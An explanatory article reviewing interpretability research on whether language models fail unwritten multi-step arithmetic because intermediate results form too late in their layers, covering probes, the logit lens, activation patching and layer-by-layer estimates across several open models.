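# Whether Late Results Limit Unwritten Multi-Step Arithmetic in Language Models

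## What does it mean for an intermediate result to arrive too late?

A language model reasons implicitly when it solves a multi-step problem without writing any of the steps. In chain of thought, it writes reasoning steps as text before it answers. To complete "(3 + 4) × 5 =" at once, a model has to compute 7 and multiply it by 5, although 7 appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The 7 is an intermediate result, meaning a value the problem requires on the way to its answer. Problems that need one can be hard for a model. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) gave questions with three numbers to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (small by current standards), and it answered fewer than one in ten correctly.

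One proposed reason is that the intermediate result arrives too late. A language model computes through a fixed number of layers, one after another. According to the late-result explanation, the model does compute the 7, but in such a late layer that too few suitable layers remain to multiply it. This meaning follows from how the models are built, but measurements are needed to determine whether it happens.

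### One forward pass

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. Different models split the same text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". For simplicity, suppose that each digit and symbol in "(3 + 4) × 5 =" is one token. The prompt then has eight token positions, from "(" to "=".

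The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors up through its layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state, so a 32-layer model that processes the eight tokens produces a grid of 256 hidden states, with one column per token and one row per layer.

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention moves information between positions. For example, it can bring to "=" something that lower layers stored at ")" or at "5". The MLP block works on each position separately and transforms the information there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this description, in which attention mostly routes and combines information, while MLP blocks often transform it or retrieve facts. If this is right, attention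 has to bring 3, + and 4 together at one position before an MLP block there can turn them into 7.

Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there:

hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel for all the layers, in which information stays unless another layer actively deletes it. The paper reports hints that some components do delete information. But if layer 10 writes a 7, it is normally still there for layer 25, so there is no comparable problem of a result arriving too early.

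After the top layer, an unembedding step converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. At "=", those scores determine the next token, ideally "35". One run from the bottom layer to the top is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token. To get a second token, the software appends the first to the text and runs the model again.

### What a layer can read

A layer can use only what lower layers have produced, at the same or earlier token positions. In the equations that Stolfo and colleagues give, attention at layer l and position t takes in only the hidden states of layer l − 1 at positions 1 to t. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) shows this as a grid on which information moves up to higher layers or right to later positions, but never down. In an ordinary model, information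 can return to lower layers only through text, as when the model writes a "7" and that token re-enters at the first layer.

A result written at layer r is therefore available only to layers above r. How soon they can use it depends on how attention and the MLP are arranged. In a standard layer, the MLP receives the output of that layer's attention, so layer r + 1 can both fetch a 7 from another position and start the multiplication. In GPT-J and some related models, attention and the MLP run in parallel and both read the output of the layer below, so layer r + 1 can fetch the 7 but the multiplication can't start until layer r + 2.

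The rule also restricts the positions where results can form. No information about "+ 4" is available at "3", so the sum can form at "4" at the earliest, and the product at "5". The 7 may well form at ")" rather than at "=", where the answer comes out, so a researcher who inspects only the last position could miss it or conclude that it formed in a later layer than it did. Forming the 7 at an earlier position still leaves the model no extra layers in which to use it. If layer 20 writes the 7 at ")", the "=" position can read it from layer 21 on, just as if layer 20 had written it at "=".

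Extra positions do let the model work in parallel. In "(3 + 4) × (2 + 6) =", it can compute the two sums in the same layers at different positions. The expression contains three operations, but its serial depth, the number of operations that must follow one another, is two, the same as for "(3 + 4) × 5 =". The number of layers limits only the serial depth.

An answer of several tokens takes several forward passes. The LLaMA models that Stolfo and colleagues tested treat each digit as a separate token, so "35" takes two. The second pass adds a position for the "3" just written, and this position goes through all the layers. But the hidden states at the old positions are the same as before, because they cannot depend on later tokens. If an intermediate result of 7 formed at layer 28 in the first pass, it forms at layer 28 again, and only the digit "3" is fed back into the first layer. The second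 pass helps little here anyway, since the model needs most of the product to get the first digit right.

### A layer budget

Some simple bookkeeping shows how late is too late. Let L be the number of layers, r the layer at which the first result becomes readable, and d the number of layers that each further step takes. Then the number of steps k that fit into one forward pass is

k ≤ 1 + (L − r)/d

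rounded down to a whole number. With L = 32 and d = 4, a first result at layer 20 leaves room for four steps, and one at layer 28 for two. These values are an illustration and describe no particular model. The table adds a few more.

| First result at layer (of 32) | Steps if d = 4 | Steps if d = 8 | Steps if d = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 28 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

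For a two-step problem such as "(3 + 4) × 5 =", then, the late-result explanation depends on how many layers the multiplication takes. If it takes four, the model runs short of layers only when the sum appears above layer 28, so a sum that appears two-thirds of the way up is no obstacle. If it takes twelve, a sum that appears above layer 20 is too late. Evidence that results form "late" is therefore not enough without an estimate of d, which is harder to measure. The second operation may take fewer layers than the first, because some of the work below r, such as recognising the digits and the brackets, does not need repeating.

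The budget also assumes that the model takes the steps one at a time. A toy experiment from a forum post, *Training a Transformer to Compose One Step Per Layer* (2026), shows a case where this holds and a case where it fails. Its author trained small 8-layer models on chains of six operations over a set of six symbols. The order of the operations matters, so the model cannot get the answer just by counting symbols. With d = 1 the formula requires the first result by the third layer, and the post sets the same deadline if its "layer 2" counts from zero. In one model the results duly climbed like a staircase, appearing at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5, each at the token position just after the operation it belonged to. (The second of these barely exceeded chance, and the author suspects that the fifth step was part of a merged lookup.)

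Another model of the same size, trained with a different objective, was also almost always right. But none of its intermediate results rose above chance before the final position, and its answer began to emerge at layer 3, too early for the model to have done six steps in sequence. The author concludes that it had memorised a table of all 46,656 combinations, although combining neighbouring pairs of symbols in parallel would also have reduced the number of sequential steps.

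Memorisation is a concern for ordinary arithmetic too. There are 729,000 problems of the form (a + b) × c with two-digit numbers, but only 1,000 with single digits, few enough for a large model to have memorised them all. A correct answer of 35 is therefore weak evidence that the model ever represented the intermediate result, 7.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a model completes "(3 + 4) × 5 =" with 32. At least three things may have gone wrong, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

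The model may have formed the intermediate result, 7, at layer 30, leaving too few layers above it to do the multiplication. In that case, lateness causes the failure, and adding layers on top or forming the 7 earlier would help.

Alternatively, the 7 formed at layer 18 and fourteen layers remained, but none of them had the weights for the next step. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and in a standard model every layer has its own. A multiplication procedure that training has built into layer 15 is missing from layer 25 unless training has built it there too. The word "suitable" in the late-result explanation includes this case but probably should not, because the remedy is more training rather than more layers. The toy experiment fits this distinction, since models that reused one set of weights in every layer, and so had each procedure available throughout, learned the step-by-step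 method more easily than standard models did.

The remaining possibility is that the model never computed the 7. Attention may have failed to bring 3 and 4 together, or the model may have produced a plausible number directly from the look of the problem. In either case, there is no layer where the 7 appeared, and so no way to count how many layers were left after it.

Training can fix more than one of these problems at once, so its results are hard to interpret. Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, another small open model, on a limited set of three-number questions, and it reached about 40% accuracy with no added layers. The later MLP blocks' share of the total effect measured across all MLP blocks also rose at the last token position, from 13.5% to 24.7%. The model therefore had enough layers for the questions it learned to answer. But fine-tuning may have supplied a missing second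 procedure, moved the first result to an earlier layer, or taught the model some shortcut, and the accuracy figure is not enough to tell which.

### Looking for the 7 inside the model

To tell the failures apart, researchers have to examine hidden states. They mostly use three techniques, and each licenses a different conclusion.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen value from hidden states. To look for the sum, a researcher runs thousands of prompts, collects the hidden states at ")" after one layer, and labels each with the correct sum. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these states and tests it on the rest. Repeating this for every layer gives the probe's accuracy at each one, and the layer where accuracy jumps is a candidate for r.

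A probe that finds an intermediate result may have done the arithmetic itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, relays the warning that a complex probe can infer features that the network does not use. Even a linear probe can compute a sum if a hidden state holds 3 and 4 as two separate magnitudes, because addition is a linear operation. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data, summarizes the consensus that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control, such as the same probe trained on shuffled labels. A failed probe shows only that this kind of classifier could not find the value at this position and layer. The sum may still be present elsewhere or in another form.

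A probe can also read a value from a model that doesn't use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, a 2020 study with synthetic data, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise irrelevant to the model's task.

The logit lens applies the unembedding step, which normally runs only after the last layer, to a hidden state from a middle layer, and so shows which tokens that state is closest to. It needs no training. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the method on GPT-2 and found that the results went from nonsense to rough guesses to good ones over successive layers. The post also contains an early form of the late-result idea, that the more layers the model uses to process its input, the fewer remain for producing the next token.

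If "7" ranks first at ")" after layer 12, that is good evidence that the sum exists there, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the sum doesn't. The token that normally follows ")" is an operator, and predicting an operator doesn't require the model to hold the 7 in a form that resembles an output. Lincroft and colleagues add that a top-ranked token may be overwritten in later layers, and that information the model uses may never rank first. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the method unreliable on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They attributed this to drift, meaning that the same feature can take a different form from layer to layer. If the lens returns nonsense in the lower layers, results will appear to arrive later than they do.

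Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. It replaces the hidden state with one from another run and checks whether the output changes. A researcher might run "(2 + 4) × 5 =", save the hidden state at ")" after layer 12, and insert it at the same place while the model processes "(3 + 4) × 5 =". If the answer moves from 35 towards 30, that hidden state carried information that the answer depends on.

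But it may have carried the digit 2 rather than the sum 6. Stolfo and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by comparing ordinary pairs of questions with pairs that share a result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the numbers in the question keeps its effect on the output in both kinds of pair, while one that carries the result loses most of its effect when the result stays the same.

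According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the direction of the swap also matters. If a researcher takes a hidden state from a run that gives the desired answer and inserts it into one that does not, the result shows whether the state is sufficient to restore that answer. The reverse swap shows whether the state is necessary. However, a component can look unnecessary because a backup takes over when the component is disturbed, and in one study such backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. Either result applies only to the prompts the researcher tried.

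A successful patch after layer 25 does not mean that the result formed at that layer, because the hidden state there contains everything that the lower layers did at that position. To find when a result forms, researchers have to patch at a range of layers. At ")" the patch starts to work once information about the numbers has reached that position, and it stops working once later positions have received the information they need. The toy experiment used a blunter method and set hidden states to zero. In the step-by-step model, erasing an intermediate result above its deadline left accuracy near 100%, while erasing it at the deadline destroyed the answer.

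A sweep of this sort can show when a model uses the intermediate result, 7, but not whether a model that failed would have succeeded with more layers after the one where the 7 appeared. To test that, researchers have tried back-patching, a method from work on two-hop factual questions. They copy a hidden state from a late layer into an earlier layer on the same prompt and rerun the model from there.

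## At which layers does a model finish a single arithmetic operation?

The layer budget depends on the layer at which a result becomes readable and the number of layers an operation takes. Both are easiest to measure in problems with one operation, such as "226 − 68 =". Several groups have traced such problems through open models and agree on the order of events. MLP blocks in the lowest layers encode each number at its own position. Attention in the middle layers copies the numbers to the last token, and MLP blocks there turn them into the answer. The groups agree less on when the answer is ready. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, estimates range from layer 16 to layer 24.

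### Tracing one calculation

Stolfo and colleagues worked out this sequence in 2023, mainly on GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They used activation patching on pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers, copying the saved output of one MLP or attention block at one token position from one run into the other. They measured the resulting shift in the answer as

indirect effect = ½ × [(P\*(a) − P(a)) / P(a) + (P(b) − P\*(b)) / P\*(b)]

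Here a is the answer to the question that supplied the saved output, b is the answer to the question that received it, and P and P\* are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. The effect is large when the swap greatly raises the probability of a or greatly lowers the probability of b.

Across the four basic operations and six ways of phrasing each, three parts of GPT-J stood out: the first layer's MLP block at the positions of the numbers, attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and MLP blocks around layer 20, also at the last token. Attention had much the same effect in pairs of questions with the same answer as in ordinary pairs, so it carries the numbers in the question. The MLP blocks in the upper half of the model, at the last token, accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect in ordinary pairs but only 4.4% when the answer stayed the same, so most of what they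 contribute concerns the result. Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic, showed similar drops.

In the same comparison, the effect in ordinary pairs peaked at the MLP blocks of layers 19 and 20 for all four operations, while in same-answer pairs it peaked at layers 14 to 18. GPT-J therefore seems to work on the operands (the numbers in the question) up to about layer 18 and to produce the result just after that, about 70% of the way through its layers.

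A control task makes it less likely that these blocks merely prepare any number for output. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-J questions that contained the answer, such as "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" On these questions, the upper MLP blocks at the last token accounted for only 8.7% of the effect.

### How the answer builds up in Llama 3 8B

Swapping whole blocks cannot show how an MLP block gets from 226 and 68 to 158. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined smaller parts, mainly in Llama 3 8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31. This model represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so "226 − 68 =" has four tokens and the model must produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

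Each attention block in the model has 32 heads, which copy information in parallel. For addition, subtraction and division, six heads in the entire model were enough. Three heads are used for all four operations. One in layer 2 copies information from the operator to the "=" position, one in layer 15 does the same for the second operand, and one in layer 16 for the first. Multiplication needed 20 heads, spread from layer 2 to layer 22.

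Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the subtraction starts before the "=". At "68" the model has access to 226 and the minus sign, so in principle it could compute 158 there and attention could copy the result. But when the researchers cut off all earlier information from the positions that these heads copy, the circuit worked as well as before, so the heads must be copying 68 itself. Linear probes support this, since they could read the answer with high accuracy only at "=" and only from layer 16 onwards, the same layer in which the first operand arrives.

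From layer 16 up, the MLP blocks do the rest of the computation, and only about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, matter. A neuron is one unit of an MLP block that adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream when certain inputs activate it. One neuron in layer 24 activates for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the scores of the tokens in that range. Others respond to the last digit of the result, or to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to simple patterns like these, and they call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". The token 158 gets the highest score because many neurons, each following a rough rule, raise its score a little, rather than because any single neuron computes it.

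To test this, they switched off neurons whose patterns fit a given problem, which lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose patterns did not fit. Switching off one type of heuristic at a time lowered accuracy by only 29 percentage points, from 95%, because the other types still supported the right answer.

For the late-result explanation, this means that the result may not form at a single layer. Its score rises over many layers, and the layer a researcher reports depends partly on how strong a signal the method requires. A rough version of the result may also be available well before the exact one.

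### Digit by digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) scored each of the same neurons by how well its activity distinguishes the pairs of digits at one place in the sum, such as 7 and 1 in the units place of 347 + 231. Neurons with high scores formed separate groups for units, tens and hundreds. The researchers then swapped the activity of one group between two sums. For example, inserting the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should give 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

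Some of the heuristics may belong to these groups. For example, a neuron that responds to even results is in the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 is in the hundreds group. Baeumel and colleagues present this as a small exploratory check.

Their swaps covered layers 15 to 24, and extending them to layer 28 made no significant difference, so the digits seem to be settled by about layer 24. But the main experiments used only sums without carries. When a swap should have carried a 1 into the next digit, that digit mostly stayed the same, so the model must handle carries somewhere else. Nobody has shown which layers handle them, and a sum with carries, such as 347 + 285, could finish in a later layer than these experiments suggest.

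*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) also found evidence for layer 24 using a different method, the logit lens. In Llama 3 8B, the correct answer was reliably among the top three tokens from around that layer.

The probe's estimate of layer 16 is hard to reconcile with this. The linear probe may be doing the addition or subtraction itself once both operands have reached "=", though this is less plausible for products. The model may also have computed much of the answer by layer 16, in a form that a trained probe can decode but that does not yet resemble an output token. Neither method shows when a second operation could use the value, which is what the layer budget requires. Layer 16 is best treated as the earliest plausible estimate of when the result is available, and layer 24 as a cautious one.

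### How long the operands can stay apart

The operands normally travel through the heads in layers 15 and 16, but the model might have other routes. Mamidanna and colleagues tested this by removing as much communication between tokens as they could.

After the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's hidden state with an average. For the token "42", they averaged over many prompts that had 42 in the same place but differed in their other numbers. The average keeps the information that the token is a 42 in an addition problem but loses what the 42 is being added to. In layers 15 and 16, they let the last token attend to all the others. In later layers, it could attend only to itself and to the marker at the start of the text. The other tokens could not exchange information with one another after the averaging.

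With all this removed, Llama 3 8B still solved 85% of the additions that the full model gets right, 99% of the subtractions, 71% of the multiplications and 89% of the divisions. On sums of three numbers, the task used to develop the method, averaging over one more layer made performance collapse. A much smaller change to the intact model, cutting the last token's attention to the other tokens in layer 15 alone, made performance drop sharply on every task.

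For bare sums, the model can therefore process the operands separately for almost half of its depth. This result is compatible with the head that copies the operator in layer 2, because the averaging changed the numbers but kept the operator. The stripped-down model solved at most 2% of the simple word problems and Python snippets that the full model gets right, so these seem to need information to move between tokens earlier.

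The pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. Their operands could stay separate for at most about 11 layers. The best stripped-down versions used nine layers of averaging followed by seven or eight layers of transfer, and preserved only 62% and 65% of the correct additions.

### What the logit lens adds, and misses

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) followed sums through GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. It applied the logit lens after attention and after the MLP block in each layer, on prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". In sums with larger numbers, the first operand became the top token after attention in some layer 49% of the time, on average at layer 21.4, and the second operand 45% of the time, on average at layer 21.0. Neither operand was ever the top token after an MLP block, which fits the idea that attention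 carries the numbers and the MLP blocks combine them.

Taken at face value, this suggests that the operands arrive about halfway through the layers, as in Llama 3 8B. But a given operand never appeared in more than half of the sums, even though the model answered 79% of them correctly and needs both numbers to do so. The researchers suggest the missing operand is present in a form the lens cannot show.

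They also swapped attention outputs between prompts. These swaps point to earlier layers than the lens does, with attention bringing in the information from the prompt in roughly layers 12 to 19. The gap between the two methods is largest for the operator. In the lens, "+" reliably becomes the top token at layer 37, but replacing the operator information at layer 14 already cut the probability of the correct answer by more than 30 percentage points. The lens shows a token when it dominates the hidden state, which can be more than 20 layers after the model has begun to use it. Results may also appear in the lens long after the model has begun to use them.

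With that caution, the lens showed the correct answer to the larger sums emerging around layers 35 to 40, with a last sharp rise in layer 44. When all the numbers were below 100, it emerged as early as layer 26.

### Comparing the models

The table collects these estimates. Each percentage is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. The papers do not all start numbering layers at the same number, so a difference of one layer is not meaningful. "Digit neurons" gives the last layer in which Baeumel and colleagues intervened for addition.

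| Model (layers) | Operands reach the last token | Probe can read result from | Other estimates for the result | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (28) | 9–18 (32–64%) | 17 (61%) | 19–20 (68–71%), swaps | Stolfo and colleagues; Mamidanna and colleagues; Nikankin and colleagues |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 9–15 (28–47%) | 14 (44%) | – | Mamidanna and colleagues; Nikankin and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 15–16 (47–50%) | 16 (50%) | 24 (75%), logit lens and digit neurons | Nikankin and colleagues; Baeumel and colleagues, 2025; Mamidanna and colleagues |
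| Llama 3 70B (80) | 39 (49%) | 39 (49%) | 56 (70%), digit neurons | Nikankin and colleagues; Baeumel and colleagues, 2025 |
| Olmo 2 7B (32) | 17–19 (53–59%) | – | 30 (94%), digit neurons | Baeumel and colleagues, 2025 |
| Gemma 2 9B (42) | 28 (67%) | – | – | Baeumel and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (44) | 12–19 (27–43%), swaps; 21 (48%), logit lens | – | from 26 (59%) for small sums, 35–40 (80–91%) for larger ones, logit lens | Baeumel and colleagues, 2026 |

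All seven models are open, date from 2021 to 2024, and are far weaker than current frontier models. Gemma 2 9B's task also differs from Llama 3's, because Gemma writes numbers one digit per token and has to produce only the next digit in each forward pass.

We can roughly estimate whether the two Llama models have enough layers for a second operation. In the 8B model, the digit neurons occupy layers 15 to 24. If an addition takes that many layers, the seven that remain are too few for a second operation of the same length. In the 70B model, the digit neurons occupy 18 layers, from 39 to 56, and the remaining 23 would be enough. If we go by the probes instead, the result is available as soon as the operands arrive, and both models have plenty of layers left, so the two methods disagree only about the 8B model.

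The digit-neuron figures also don't establish the exact layer where the addition ends. Baeumel and colleagues chose the upper limits by checking in which layers these neurons were still numerous and still identified the digits well, which is a reasonable way to choose where to intervene. The second operation need not take as many layers as the first.

### Does the result have to form this late?

These measurements don't show that a model could not finish sooner. Training scores a model on the output of its last layer, so for "226 − 68 =", a model that has 158 ready at layer 16 scores no better than one that has it ready at layer 31, provided both give it the same final probability. Using more layers may even help, since each can add heuristics in favour of the right token. Training also doesn't reward the model for having 158 ready at "68", where the next token to predict is "=". Mamidanna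 and colleagues suspect that this is why the calculation happens only at the last token.

Some evidence suggests that the timing can vary. Pythia 6.9B has as many layers as Llama 3 8B, yet it starts to move the operands earlier, and a probe can read its answers two layers sooner. It is also much worse at arithmetic. In tests by Mamidanna and colleagues, it got 58% of additions right, while Llama 3 8B got 96%, so it doesn't show that a model can finish early and still be accurate.

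The small sums in GPT-NeoX-20B are better evidence because a single model finishes some problems about ten layers before others, and it gets 97% of the small sums right. But it may have memorised many of them. The figures for larger sums also average over all the problems, including the 21% that the model got wrong, which probably makes the correct answer seem to appear at a later layer than it does when the model succeeds.

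Llama 3 8B needs at least some of the processing in its first half, even though the operands do not have to meet there. When Mamidanna and colleagues skipped those layers by inserting the raw vector for each token at layer 15, the model got nothing right. It also got nothing right when they ran each number through the early layers without the rest of the problem. Performance also suffered when they began the transfer stage at layer 6 or below. So perhaps the first seven layers have to prepare the numbers, and about eight more could be used for arithmetic.

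The trained model can't use that room, however. When the researchers let the last token collect the operands earlier, it still needed the attention in layers 15 and 16. The weights that transfer the operands are in those layers, and the heuristics that use them are in the layers above. To produce the result earlier, the model would have to be trained to do both the transfer and the heuristics in lower layers.

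Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, show that a model can perform an operation with few layers when it learns nothing else. They trained a transformer with about 700,000 parameters and 12 layers in total to add or multiply binary numbers up to 127. It was almost perfect on problems it had not seen in training. Those 12 layers handle all the steps from encoding the digits to producing the output. But the model writes its answer one binary digit at a time, starting from the right, so it uses 8 forward passes for a sum and 14 for a product. Llama 3 8B produces the whole number in one pass, and most of its training has nothing to do with arithmetic.

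The figures for single operations therefore show when these models finish, but not how early they could finish. Problems with two operations are a better test, because getting the first result late can prevent the model from reaching the answer.

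## When a problem needs several operations, where do the intermediate results appear?

The few studies that look directly for intermediate results mostly find them in the upper half of the layers, and sometimes do not find them at all. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, they most often appear about two-thirds of the way up, and the model still gets the answer right. In a Mistral model trained to skip its written steps, they appear in later layers as problems get longer, until the model fails. This is the most direct evidence in arithmetic for the late-result explanation, but the study looked at only one token position.

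### Two operations in a small Llama model

Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, looked for intermediate results in expressions with three single-digit numbers, such as "2 + 3 × 3 =" and "(3 + 4) × 5 =". Each expression combined addition or subtraction with multiplication or division, with or without brackets. The researchers gave 8,547 expressions to Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, and kept the 4,401 it answered correctly. They then used the logit lens to check whether the intermediate result appeared at each layer, either as a numeral or as a word ("9" or "nine").

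In 2,799 of these expressions (63.6%), the intermediate result became the top token somewhere between layers 16 and 27, most often at layers 18 and 19. The researchers also decoded the attention and MLP outputs separately in the layer where the value first appeared. In every case, it became the top token only after the MLP block, which matches the role of these blocks in single operations.

If layer numbering starts at 0, a result at layer 18 or 19 leaves eight or nine layers for the second operation. That was apparently enough, since the model got all these expressions right. So an intermediate result that appears two-thirds of the way through the layers is not necessarily too late, at least when the numbers are below ten.

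We can't tell from the study whether lateness explains the failures, because the researchers set aside the 4,146 expressions that the model got wrong. If lateness does explain them, the intermediate result should tend to appear in higher layers in those expressions than in the ones the model solved. The same method could test this.

The lens may also show values that the model doesn't go on to use. Some intermediate results first appeared around layer 27, with hardly any layers left to use them, yet the model answered correctly. The lens ranks possible outputs, so in "2 + 3 × 3 =", 9 may rank first as a rough guess at the answer, 11. Checking how often an equally close number, such as 13, ranks first would help rule this out. In an expression like "3 + 4 × 1 =", the intermediate result, 4, is already in the prompt, so the lens may show it even if the model hasn't computed it.

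The researchers tested which layers matter by setting the attention output of one layer at a time to zero. In layer 0 this made 95.7% of the answers wrong, and in layers 1, 5 and 7 between 21% and 42%. Above layer 19 it had little effect, so by then the numbers have probably reached the positions where the model uses them. The same intervention also made the intermediate result appear less often. The most important layers for this effect are 5, 11 and 19 according to the paper's text, but 9, 13 and 19 according to a caption.

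The model also has to determine which operation comes first. A classifier could read this from the hidden states of the operator tokens with 100% accuracy right after attention in layer 0. That accuracy looks too high for some expressions. For example, "2 × 3 + 4" and "2 × (3 + 4)" are identical up to the "×", so the hidden state there can't distinguish them unless the tokenizer joins the sign to the bracket. The researchers also swapped selected entries between the vectors for "+" and "×", aiming for instance to change the answer to "2 + 3 × 3 =" from 11 to 15, and in several expressions this changed the model's top answer. If the order of operations is available this early, a slow decision about it probably doesn't delay the intermediate result.

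### Why a probe finds the same value in the first layers

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the intermediate result. It did well from layer 0 onwards, about 16 layers before the lens showed anything. The two findings are compatible because a probe can succeed when the model's activations contain much less than a finished result.

The researchers scored the probe by R², the share of the variation in the intermediate result that its predictions account for. A high R² does not require any multiplication. Suppose that a hidden state holds two digits, b and c, as separate magnitudes. For digits from 1 to 9, the best linear prediction of their product is

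b × c ≈ 5b + 5c − 25

and this accounts for 88% of the variation. It gives 10 for 3 × 4 and 65 for 9 × 9, so a model could not get the right answer from it, but the probe would look successful. Sums are easier still for a linear probe, and one layer of attention is enough to bring the two numbers together.

After layer 0, the probe is therefore more likely to be detecting the information needed to compute the intermediate result than the result itself. The lens can place the result too late, because the next operation may be able to use a value before it ranks first. The late-result explanation depends on when the next operation can use the result, which is somewhere between these two readings.

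The gap is large enough to change the conclusion. If each further operation took eight layers, the model could fit four operations in total if the first result appeared at layer 0, but only two if it appeared at layer 19. Swapping hidden states between expressions with different numbers but the same intermediate result, as Stolfo and colleagues did for single operations, could narrow the gap.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) shows that the problem also arises with larger numbers and with measures other than R². The study re-tests work by Kudo and colleagues on two-step problems, in which b is the sum or difference of two numbers and a is another number plus or minus b. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe could read b with 64% accuracy before the model had written any reasoning. But under the study's rule, fixed in advance, none of the results showed that the model had already computed b.

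### Sums that may need no intermediate result

A model may also skip the intermediate result. To complete "3 + 4 + 5 =", it could compute 7 first or add all three numbers at once.

Mamidanna and colleagues tested sums of three numbers in Llama 3 8B, which gets 99.4% of them right. When the model could combine the numbers only at the last token, from layer 15 on, it still solved 99.5% of the sums it had solved before. So for nearly all of these sums, it did not need to add the first two numbers as soon as it had read them. Three attention heads, one for each number, bring much of the information about the numbers to the last token.

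The answer appears around layer 24, so the model adds three numbers in about eight layers, roughly the same ones it uses for two. If a second addition takes no extra layers, the model probably does the additions in parallel.

Models can also fail at three-number problems for reasons unrelated to depth. Llama 3 8B solves 29.6% of problems of the form A − B + C, while Llama 3.1 8B solves 97.7%. Both models have 32 layers, so the difference must come from training.

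Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B works through arithmetic step by step. They replaced the hidden state of one token at one layer with an uninformative average and measured how much the output changed. All the tokens of an arithmetic problem mattered about equally up to the middle of the model and very little above it. A model that calculated step by step should still need the numbers for the later steps in higher layers, so they conclude that the model does not build later steps on earlier ones.

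But this experiment only shows when the model stops reading from the positions of the numbers. If the model gathers all the numbers at the last token at once, as Llama 3 8B does, it could still carry out the operations one after another in later layers, and the experiment would give the same result.

In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B. The outputs of later layers changed relatively little, even though the final prediction got worse. This is hard to reconcile with a long chain of operations in the upper half, each depending on the one before. However, the prompts were ten examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with written solutions, and few tokens should require several operations at once when the steps are written out.

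### Training models to drop their written steps

Longer problems demand more of a model's layers, but many models cannot solve them without writing out the steps. Researchers have therefore trained models to solve them this way, and two of the training methods come from teams that share members.

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, started with a "teacher" model that writes out its steps. Its hidden states form a grid, with one column per written token and one row per layer. The researchers took one hidden state from each layer along the grid's diagonal, from the lowest layer at the first token to the highest layer at the last. They trained a "student" model to produce the answer from these states instead of from the written steps. Then they trained an "emulator" to predict the same states from the problem alone, so the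 teacher was no longer needed. Finally, they joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair on the answers.

The method was meant to run the steps up through the layers rather than along the text. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, used it to get 97% of multiplications of two four-digit numbers right, but only 10% with five-digit numbers. GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, got 96% right for both lengths. The paper suggested that the method might need enough layers for the intermediate calculations.

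A year later, a different training method brought the same 12-layer model to 95% accuracy on five-digit numbers and 99% on nine-digit numbers. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) describe the method, Stepwise Internalization, in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They first trained the model to write every step. They then continued training while deleting the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, until only the problem and the answer were left. For nine-digit numbers, this removed 246 tokens of working.

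So 12 layers were already enough for five-digit numbers. The 2023 method puts the steps into a single column of hidden states at the end of the problem, whereas Stepwise Internalization lets the model spread them over all the positions of the input. The model did much worse when the researchers deleted steps from the end instead of the start, which supports this explanation. They suspect that deleting from the end left only a few positions in which to do the deleted work. The model also writes its product one digit at a time, starting from the units, so it gets about 18 forward passes to multiply two nine-digit numbers.

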